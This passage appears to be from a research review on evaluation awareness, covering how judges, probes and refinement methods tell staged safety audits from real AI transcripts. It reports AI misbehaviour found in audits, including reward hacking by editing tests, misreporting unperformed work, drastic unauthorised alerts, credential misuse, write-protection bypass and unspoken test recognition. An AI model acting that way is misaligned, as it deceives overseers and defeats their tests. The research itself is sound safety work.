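Both judges were more likely to accept a staged transcript as real when it came second. Moving it from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 described a transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

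Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of either position, but position bias still pulls the average towards 50%, which makes the staged transcripts look more realistic than the judge finds them. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 40% of comparisons regardless of content and is always right in the rest. It then picks the staged transcript as real 40% of the time when that transcript is second and never when it is first. The average is 20%, whereas it would be 0% without the bias.

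The discrepancy was even larger in Menon's second experiment, in which the same judges rated every transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No staged transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, so these ratings imply a win rate of 0% for staged transcripts. Their actual win rate, averaged over both orders, was between 28% and 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and between 4.4% and 7% with Opus 4.5.

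In the simple model above, a position gap of 7 to 9 points would by itself produce an average of 3.5% to 4.5%, which is most of what Opus 4.5 showed. Sonnet 4.5's gap would produce 15% to 21.5%, well short of the 28% to 45% it showed, so something else about seeing two transcripts together must have made it less certain. Menon leaves open which format better reflects the awareness that matters in a test. The single ratings are more informative here for estimating how far apart two sets are, because if one method separates the sets, they differ, even if another method fails to separate them.

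Each scenario type had only 50 distinct pairs, and both judges came from the same company. The staged transcripts were coding sessions with tools and the real ones were chats, which may have made the single ratings unusually easy to separate. The order effect reappeared with Sonnet 4.5 when Menon staged transcripts using Kissane and colleagues' method. A pilot with Opus 4.5 on those transcripts could not show an effect, because the staged transcript never won, even when it came second, the favoured position.

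### Real transcripts that look like tests

A judge that labels most staged transcripts as tests may also label many real ones as tests. Kissane and colleagues found such false alarms when Sonnet 4.5 rated real transcripts alone. The ratings were bimodal, with many near each end of the scale, and the judge sometimes confidently labelled ordinary coding sessions as tests. A cut-off at the middle of the scale would therefore misclassify some real transcripts, and the judge's confidence would not reveal these errors.

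When the researchers paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 judged the harmful chats least realistic and the coding sessions most realistic, with chats from vulnerable users in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, examined Sonnet 4.5's stated reasons for its verdicts on audits for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When it correctly identified the audit, it often cited harmful content or a story that unfolded too neatly. When it mistook the real chat for the audit, it still cited harmful content but rarely a neat story. An overly neat story was therefore a better sign of staging than harmful content.

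Even a perfect copy of a real harmful chat would lose most of its comparisons with ordinary coding sessions, so 50% is the wrong target for a harmful scenario. The developer needs to know how real harmful transcripts score against the same reference set, just as Lim and Neo measured a baseline of 0.43 for real sessions.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the task from that of the staging. They took real coding sessions from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where they work, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. They then staged the same tasks with a modified version of Petri. On these matched tasks, the best judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked the staged session 62% of the time, and most judges did worse than chance. But when the researchers used the same software to stage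 opportunities to sabotage safety research, every judge found those sessions more test-like than real ones. The judges' explanations often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

Souly and colleagues call the two sources of suspicion environment-driven and task-driven. They argue that task-driven suspicion harms a test less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. For example, an agent that behaves well whenever a request looks dangerous would also behave well on real dangerous requests. The argument does not hold for situations that real users have not yet created, which include many that worry safety researchers most.

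False alarms also depend on the wording of the question. In a comment on the 2025 interim report, a researcher described asking Claude Sonnet 4 similar questions about 100 samples of Anthropic's internal coding traffic. When asked three times whether each sample served a user or a test, the model answered "user" every time for 94 of them. The other six looked as if they might really be internal tests. A second question, framed as a request from an auditor looking for synthetic conversations, produced many more false alarms, even on obviously ordinary work.

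### Rubric scores and human judges

Some developers rate generated scenarios for realism without comparing them with any real ones. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios to test whether agents covertly pursue goals of their own. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rated 200 of them on 14 criteria, such as whether the agent's role is plausible and whether the task is feasible with the tools provided. The average rating was 3.21 on a scale from 1 to 4.

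Such a score measures something different from the realism win rate. Each scenario can be plausible while the set as a whole is far from real use, for instance because every repository is tidy and every user is polite. Without ratings of real scenarios on the same rubric, nobody can tell whether 3.21 is high or low. Real scenarios might score lower, since real work is often confusing and badly specified. Qwen3-32B was one of the three models that wrote the scenarios, so it was rating some of its own output.

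The rubric can still expose particular faults. When people rated 40 of the scenarios, they scored the environment's plausibility at 3.83, but the task's solvability at only 2.70 and the choice of tools at 2.93. A developer can act on those lower scores more easily than on a win rate.

People and models do not always agree on what looks real. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) used 120 sets of three prompts about contested political issues. Each set contained one prompt from real chat logs, one made by inserting a topic into a fixed template, and one that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real prompts as examples. Three people and three language models ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The table shows how often each kind of prompt ranked first.

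| Judges and prompts | Real | Templated | Written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all prompts | 39.2% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Models, all prompts | 39.5% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| People, requests for an opinion | 41.7% | 26.6% | 31.7% |
| Models, requests for an opinion | 25.7% | 15.7% | 58.6% |

People and models both found the templated prompts least convincing, the models more strongly so. They disagreed most over requests for the model's opinion. People slightly preferred the real ones, while the models ranked the generated ones first more than twice as often as the real ones. The models evidently detected a difference but tended to mistake the generated requests for the real ones. If a developer kept only the generated prompts that such a judge found most realistic, the resulting set could resemble real use less than the original set did.

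The models also agreed with one another much more than the people did, scoring 0.65 against the people's 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The human results are a weak standard because they come from only three people, who often disagreed. The models could also agree and still be wrong, since they may share the same mistaken idea of how people write.

### Recognition when asked and unprompted suspicion

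All of these methods measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks of the possibility while working. To study the latter, researchers usually have another model search the tested model's reasoning and messages for remarks about being tested. The results of this search also need checking. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* compared several judges with human labels on 65 flagged transcripts, and a judge that looked only for such remarks matched the human labels better than one that scored many qualities at once.

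The two measures can rank models differently. Souly and colleagues found that the early version of Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests when asked, but mentioned the possibility of a test less often. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With extended reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%.

A later comparison by the same institute, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), shows a wider gap between how often models identify tests when asked and how often they mention them spontaneously. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and the next version, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The newer model may have thought about tests less often while working, or it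 may have thought about them without saying so, and counting remarks cannot distinguish these explanations. The same problem affects GPT-5.5, which rarely voiced suspicion during standard audits but picked out the audit 99% of the time when asked.

Spontaneous remarks are therefore a lower bound on awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat answers to direct questions as an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested, and that it can report whatever its behaviour responds to. Meshi and colleagues' small Gemini model did little better than chance at spotting simulated shoppers until training made it almost perfect, so the text contained far more information than the model's earlier answers revealed. An agent trained on many generated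 scenarios might respond to such information without being able to report it.

Models also raise false alarms unprompted, voicing suspicion of real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful chats, the models did this about 1% of the time. Donnelly and colleagues found a higher rate in Qwen3.5-27B, which voiced suspicion that someone meant to test it in 9.5% of real WildChat conversations. It did so on none of the questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, though it often remarked that they looked like test questions.

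### Probes on a model's internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text, instead of asking the model a question. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B by averaging the activations for test-related and deployment-related text separately and taking the difference. The probe scores a new prompt by how strongly its activations point in that direction.

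The best probe separated tests from real use with an AUC of 0.829 on one dataset. Another, which transferred better to other data, scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The probes' scores are probably a little high, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same dataset to choose which layer to read. When they applied the second probe to four existing tests of deception, it classified 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts as test-like.

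Devbunova asked whether such probes detect tests or only the benchmark format. The experiment varied the two independently, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The tests in benchmark format were exam questions, and the real requests in casual format were users' messages. Another model rewrote users' messages as exam questions to produce the real requests in benchmark format. The casual tests were the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the share of each kind that the probe classified as a test.

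| Training data for the probe | Exam questions | Casual lines from a benchmark | Real requests | Real requests rewritten as exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and real requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

A probe trained in the usual way had learned to detect the format. Its output hardly changed when real requests were rewritten in formal, academic language without the exam layout, so it was responding to layout rather than tone. Neither probe classified any prompt from two collections of harmful requests as a test, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' probe had flagged most of the deception prompts in their study. The models and datasets differ, but this contrast is a reason not to treat a probe's output as the model's belief.

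Devbunova concludes from the second row that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer reveals the answer. The evidence for this is less convincing than the evidence of failure. Each of the four kinds came from its own source, and the probe trained on examples from all four, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. The first line of an everyday dialogue also seems unlikely to contain anything that would reveal a test.

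Matching prompts more closely reduces the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and only their wording suggests a test or real use. Such a probe may still learn to detect words like "benchmark", which a carefully written safety test would avoid.

All these probes lack a record of whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues created such a record by training Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset they used, which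 suggests that the sign at least partly tracked the idea of being tested.

The researchers then checked whether probes built on the original model could predict the sign before it appeared. Across four datasets, the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661. Its AUC was 0.794 on WildChat but close to chance on two of the others. Two methods that read activations in more elaborate ways had median AUCs of 0.717 and 0.632. Some of the better results were suspect. In one dataset, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

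The sign appeared mostly when the prompt looked like an exam. It was present in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but in only 0.2% of answers in the *Agentic misalignment* scenarios, where it stayed rare even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current probes can miss unspoken recognition of exam-like prompts, but almost no evidence of how they would perform on agent trajectories.

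## Experiments that make generated scenarios harder to distinguish

A judge that can tell generated scenarios from real ones does not show which differences between them affect the agent. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of a scenario and measuring the scenario's realism and the agent's behaviour before and after. If the scenario becomes harder to identify as generated and the agent acts as before, the removed difference probably had little effect on it. If the agent's behaviour also changes, the scenario may have become more convincing, or the edit may have given the agent a different task. These two explanations are hard to separate in most of the experiments so far.

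### Real prompts, tools and codebases

In an ordinary Petri audit, the auditor model invents the system prompt, the tools and the code. Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor a library of real ones, with an index and tools for searching and copying. They used five debugging tasks, each with a test that no correct program could pass and an instruction not to touch the tests. An agent that edits the test anyway is reward hacking, or satisfying the check without doing the work. Across 50 audits, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, agent and judge, the library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% and lowered the corresponding AUC from 0.95 to 0.67.

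The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. But with 50 audits per condition, two rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to reach significance, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change. When Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model known for reward hacking, the more realistic audits produced slightly more reward hacking, with wide error bars. They also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. The judge still picks out two staged sessions in three, so the audits are far from realistic enough to produce that certainty.

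With the library, the judge described far fewer audits as "too clean" and cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often in its stated reasons. It cited contradictory tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

The library did not help when the task looked like a test. In one scenario, the agent works through small editing jobs until it gets an alert that a newer model will replace it, and the shutdown script is editable. Even with real resources, the win rate stayed near 0% against the mixed reference set. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the auditor's instructions so that the threat arose during a long machine-learning project. This raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. Similarly, giving the auditor real users' messages as examples did not substantially improve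 chat scenarios that tested for sycophancy.

### Revising each step with the tested model's criticism

Even with a real codebase to copy from, the auditor has to write the user's messages and the tool results during the session. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* introduces critique refinement, which revises each message and tool result before the agent sees it.

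1. The auditor drafts its next step, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A separate copy of the tested model reads the session and the draft, and explains what makes them look like a test.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use.
5. The winner goes through further rounds or competes with the winners of parallel chains, and the session continues with the best version.

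The main experiment ran four parallel chains of two rounds each on 149 scenarios. The table gives its realism win rates and those for DISH, a method for coding scenarios (described in the part after next).

| Tested model | Standard audit | Critique refinement | Standard coding audit | Coding audit with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
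| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Repeated criticism produced most of the improvement. With Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds in a single chain raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among as many as eight unrevised drafts barely raised it. According to the researchers, this is because a critique identifies a flaw that the next draft can remove, whereas a fresh draft comes from the same auditor with the same tendencies.

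The revisions also moved the audits away from what they were meant to test. A judge scored how faithfully each audit followed its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for Sonnet 4.6 after 16 rounds, and from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 in the main setting. To find out why GPT-5.5 did worse, the researchers took ten badly affected scenarios and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 49% of its critiques took the specific aim of the test into account, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's. Win rates still rose in scenarios that stayed close to their instructions, so this drift does not explain all of the improvement.

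#### Why harmful behaviour rose in some models and fell in another

The more realistic audits changed the agents' behaviour in different directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for concerning behaviour rose by about 0.12 for Sonnet 4.6 in a comparison of some 50 scenarios. It also rose for Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell by about 0.05 for GPT-5.5. If models simply behaved better when they suspected a test, more convincing audits should have raised all four scores.

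To explain the results, the researchers examined the audits and found that critique refinement had changed them in much the same way for every model: harmful requests became less blunt, problems built up more slowly, and sessions grew longer. The share of GPT-5.5's audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%. How each model responded to these changes depended on its own weaknesses.

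- *Going along with disguised harm.* In one scenario the agent is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The standard system prompt admitted this, and every model refused to help. The refined prompt read like ordinary shop software, and Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them before catching itself a turn later. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still refused. Across all scenarios, the number of Sonnet 4.6 audits with a high score for this kind of behaviour rose from 4 to 19.
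- *Misreporting in long tasks.* Opus 4.8 sometimes reported work it had not done, such as sending an email when it had no email tool. High scores for this group of faults rose from 5 audits to 14. The shorter standard audits had given it fewer opportunities.
- *Drastic action without permission.* In one standard audit, GPT-5.5 monitored pollution at a power station. Told to stand down while a falsified report was about to go out, it alerted the regulator anyway. The refined version had no such order and no imminent falsified report, and the plant manager remained reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. Its audits with a high score for unrequested initiative fell from 13 to 5.

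This account fits the transcripts, but it means that critique refinement changed the temptations in the audits as well as making the audits harder to recognise. GPT-5.5's score fell just as much in audits that still followed their instructions closely, so an audit's high score for following instructions does not guarantee that the agent faced an equivalent situation.

### Rewriting prompts to raise a probe's score

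The same problem is more severe in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that edited single prompts. The researchers started with 371 role-playing prompts that tempt a model to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt to make it sound more natural, and Nguyen and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored them on how closely they resembled real use. The researchers kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if no version beat it.

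Rewriting the prompts raised the share that the probe classified as real use from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes to the sentences gave 15.1%. Six models then answered the original and rewritten prompts. On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points after rewriting, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 24 honest answers to the original prompts and 141 to the rewritten ones. The smallest model, with 20 billion parameters, hardly changed.

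Xiong and colleagues attribute these shifts to evaluation awareness, but their examples suggest a simpler cause. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. Claude answers in character with an invented technical problem. In the rewritten version, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude advises honesty. Playing a dishonest character and advising a real person are different tasks, and a model could respond to them differently even if evaluation awareness played no part.

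Their other evidence does not settle the matter. Deception fell more when the probe's score rose more, but a rewrite that moves further from role-play could easily produce both effects. The researchers used the random changes as a control only for the probe's score, not for the models' behaviour. A more informative control would turn role-plays into requests for advice without raising the score, or raise the score while keeping the role-play. The researchers also chose the rewrites using Llama-3.3-70B's activations, which biases the results in favour of that model, and it showed the strongest effect on their summary measure.

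### Running the agent in its real software

An experiment can leave the task unchanged and change only the software around the agent. DISH, short for Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, runs the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The product supplies its usual system prompt, tool definitions and reminders. DISH intercepts the traffic between the product and the model so that the auditor can still play the user and make up the tool results.

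As the table above shows, DISH raised the win rate for all five models on 24 coding scenarios, but only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5. DISH alone left the rate of voiced suspicion roughly unchanged. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for most models, with the largest increase for Gemini 3.5 Flash (from 0.31 to 0.41), and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

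The re-creations of 50 real coding sessions are a stricter test because they hold the task fixed. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four models, but combining the two methods did not consistently raise it further. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% even with the better of the two methods. The tasks were ordinary and unsuspicious, so the judge must have been responding mostly to the simulated environment and the agent's actions in it.

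### Continuing real sessions

Lim and Neo reduce how much text the auditor has to invent. In a continuation audit, a language model picks a natural point to cut a real coding session. The auditor then plays the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, steering towards the situation under test. The resulting sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the complete real sessions they came from and 0.29 for scenarios that the auditor built from scratch for the same three tests.

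The right baseline for the continuations is the source sessions' average of 0.43, not 0.5, because a continuation inherits whatever makes its source look more or less real to the judge. The source sessions and the reference set were not random samples of the same population, so the source average need not be 0.5. Lim and Neo chose source sessions without recorded misbehaviour, whereas a third of the reference sessions contained some. With only ten source sessions in this comparison, chance could also move the average.

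The 90 audits in the comparison came from ten source sessions, each used nine times, once for every combination of three agents and three tests. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. This intraclass correlation of 0.92 gives a design effect of about 8.4, so the 90 audits estimate the average win rate about as precisely as 11 independent audits would. Comparing each audit with its own source removes most of the variation between sessions. The resulting interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 1.5, so any loss of realism in these continuations was much smaller than the gap of 13 or 14 points that separates both them and their sources from scenarios built from scratch. Ten sessions are too few to show how well the method works across the variety of real coding work.

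The design also makes the judge's job hard because the judge reads the whole transcript, including the real opening. The sessions in Lim and Neo's pool have a median length of eight turns. A clumsy continuation might therefore lose few comparisons because most of the text around it is real. Showing the judge two continuations of the same opening, one real and one generated, would test the auditor's writing more directly.

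Agents behaved very differently in tests with similar realism. Average win rates for the three tests differed by less than 2 percentage points, but the agents used a colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of sessions, depending on the model, and bypassed a file's write protection in 87% to 94%. Adding an explicit rule against editing protected files to the project's instructions cut the bypass rate to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13% for Kimi K3. This short rule changed the result far more than most gains in realism have, although scenarios with and without it might be hard to distinguish with a classifier.

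### Replaying production traffic

A company with its own users can start from the openings of real conversations on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation after a user's message. They then had the next model write the reply. Comparing how often the model misbehaves in these replies with how often it misbehaves after release shows how well the method predicts real use.

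When GPT-5.2 examined conversations one at a time, it classified 5.12% of the simulated ones and 5.38% of the real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the sessions from conventional evaluations. The similar rates for simulated and real conversations show that replaying real conversations adds few obvious signs of a test. They do not prove that the two are indistinguishable, because the model never had to tell them apart.

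In 13 cases across three releases, a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

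The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained even with no change in what users asked, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. A simulation that doesn't look like a test can therefore still give a wrong estimate of how often a behaviour occurs.

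Coding agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. A separate experiment on employees' Codex sessions used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of online services. Another copy of GPT-5.4 was given the shared opening with a real and a simulated ending, and had to pick the real one. In a direct comparison that continuation audits lack, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had them all.

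Outside researchers rarely have such records, so the team also replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations. Estimates from these chats differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Old public chats can therefore give a rough idea of which problems are common, but the team did not test whether this is also true for agents.

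### Optimising against a classifier

Once a developer uses a judge's verdicts to improve a generator, those verdicts become weaker evidence of realism. The judge's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance between the generated and real sets, and changes to the generator can reduce that bound without reducing the distance much. Suppose every generated user mentions a deadline and works in a four-file repository, while no real user does either. If the judge responds only to deadlines, removing them reduces its accuracy to chance, but a classifier that counts files can still separate the two sets perfectly.

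Training can even push a simulator past the point of looking human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small model to write users' messages, using a larger model as the judge. The judge compared each message with a real one and gave a score s from 1, if the real message seemed more human, to 7, if the generated one did. The reward was

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

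The researchers capped the score at 5 because in early trials the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated much more human than real ones, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. The cap still rewards messages that seem slightly more human than real ones, since a judge who sees no difference should answer 4. In the final evaluation, a different model and 360 people judged the messages. People picked the simulated chat message as the human one 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points, so the simulator's chat messages may still have seemed more human than real ones despite the cap. For Reddit posts, people picked the simulated one 50% of the time.

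A simulator trained this way can also become worse at modelling real users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training against a judge lowered the probability that a simulator assigned to what people had written. The paper's method limits the judge's influence. A model without assistant training writes several candidate messages, and an assistant model selects one without rewriting it. Choosing the best of N candidates can make any message at most N times as likely as before, so the total variation distance from the original generator is at most 1 − 1/N, a limit that does not apply to rewriting. This is consistent with the results for critique refinement, where selection alone changed little and repeated revision changed both realism and content.

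For safety tests, the most serious risk is that the generator learns to write ordinary tasks that give the agent no opportunity to misbehave. Suppose every session contains a credential and the agent misuses it in 20% of them. If revision removes the credential from half of the sessions, the misuse rate falls to 10% and the realism win rate probably rises, although the agent has not changed. Some of GPT-5.5's refined audits consisted of routine work until they reached the turn limit, and in some of Lim and Neo's sessions the agent never came across the colleague's credentials. Calculating the rate only over sessions where the agent had an opportunity to misbehave would correct it, provided that the agent's own choices did not determine whether the opportunity arose.

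Scoring audits against real transcripts that weren't used to select them also guards against overstated win rates. The critique refinement researchers tried spending a similar amount of compute on longer audits with many branches and keeping the most realistic branch. When they used the same real transcripts for selection and scoring, Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 26%. When they selected with half of the transcripts and scored with the other half, the rate was 18%, still well above the 9% for standard audits. For Opus 4.8, the same change lowered the win rate from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for standard audits, so its apparent improvement came from selecting branches that happened to score well on the transcripts used to choose them.

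The judge needs a similar check, because critique refinement used copies of the tested model as critic, selector and final judge. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged each other's coding audits, critique refinement and DISH still improved on the standard audits, though the size of the gains changed. When the researchers removed the text that DISH had inserted from the transcripts, most models kept their gains, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's win rate fell back to about the level of standard audits. For that model, the judge had been responding to the product's system prompt and tools rather than to a more realistic session. Using the tested model as critic also gives it some control over its own audit. The researchers saw no sign that any model exploited this, but they did not test for it.

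A developer can also improve the judge along with the generator. Williams and colleagues did this over eight rounds, alternately revising the tool simulator's instructions to make its output harder to detect and the judge's instructions to improve detection. The final win rate of 49.5% is therefore more convincing than the same figure from a judge that had never changed. But they revised only the judge's instructions and did not train it on examples. Such training turned Meshi and colleagues' small Gemini model from a poor detector into an almost perfect one. A classifier trained on the simulator's latest output might therefore still distinguish that output from real sessions.

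## High accuracy from superficial differences

A trained classifier may still separate generated scenarios from real ones after a developer has fixed every flaw a judge can identify. The remaining difference could be an implausible user or the way a logging tool rounds its timestamps. Experiments outside agent research, in which a classifier predicts which dataset an image or text came from, show how much accuracy trivial differences can produce.

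### Naming the source of an image

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 object recognition datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Some datasets favoured city streets and others single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars. These are differences in what the images show, and they would matter to a program that has to find cars.

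In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) used much larger and more varied collections: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain images from across the web. A neural network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters, rather than the usual millions, reached 72.4%.

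As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three sets. Networks could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections. To rule out trivial cues such as traces of compression, they also retrained the network on images with distorted colours, added noise, blur or reduced resolution. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, and they concluded that the network was using more than low-level signatures. It had also learned something about content. A linear classifier on features from a network trained only to name the three collections identified 27.7% of objects in a standard test, compared with 6.7% using features from an untrained network.

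### Traces of image resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, identified traces of image resizing as a low-level cue that those distortions had probably not removed. Original image sizes differ between collections, but networks need all images in one size, here 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. Three experiments tested whether networks use these traces.

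- *Meaningless textures.* The researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640, a size common in CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% to CC.
- *Resizing twice.* Shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 by 224 lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.
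- *Traces alone.* The researchers shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences reached 88–89%, more than on the images themselves.

These results are good evidence that resolution can produce high accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much the original accuracy depended on it. The textures show only what a network does when it has no other cue. Shrinking an image to 112 by 112 pixels also destroys some of its content, and the difference between an image and its blurred copy still contains fine detail, such as the outlines of objects.

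### Testing the case for clustering

To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou stopped training on source labels. They used DINOv2, a network trained to give similar features to different crops and colourings of the same picture, to extract features from each image. They then grouped the images into three clusters and matched the clusters to the three collections. The most accurate matching was correct for 46.95% of images. They call this near chance and conclude that trained classifiers greatly overstate differences in content.

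Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. With tens of thousands of images, luck cannot explain an accuracy of 46.95% when chance is 33.3%. Matching clusters to collections is also only one rule for naming the source, so its accuracy is a lower bound on what the best rule could achieve. A linear classifier trained with source labels on the same features reached 66.91%.

Clustering can miss real differences because it groups items by whatever varies most. Suppose a generated set and a real set of scenarios each contain half coding tasks and half office work, and every generated user mentions a deadline while no real user does. Two clusters would probably separate coding from office work, so predicting the source from the cluster would be correct 50% of the time. A classifier trained to predict the source would score 100% by detecting mentions of a deadline, which could well affect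 an agent.

One of Saleknia and Sabokrou's checks shows this insensitivity. They enlarged DataComp images with software that sharpens a picture without changing what it shows, then tried to separate the enlarged images from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01%, while a linear classifier on the same features scored 76.61%. They count this in favour of clustering because the difference is superficial, but the method could also miss differences that matter.

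The same check also casts doubt on the linear classifier's 66.91% accuracy, some of which may come from resolution, so neither figure measures the true difference in content. The datasets certainly differ somewhat in content. Among the correctly clustered images, CC's mostly showed people and interiors, DataComp's showed products and logos, and YFCC's showed outdoor scenes. An ideal classifier that used only content would probably score above 47%, but these experiments cannot show how far above.

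### Fingerprints in text

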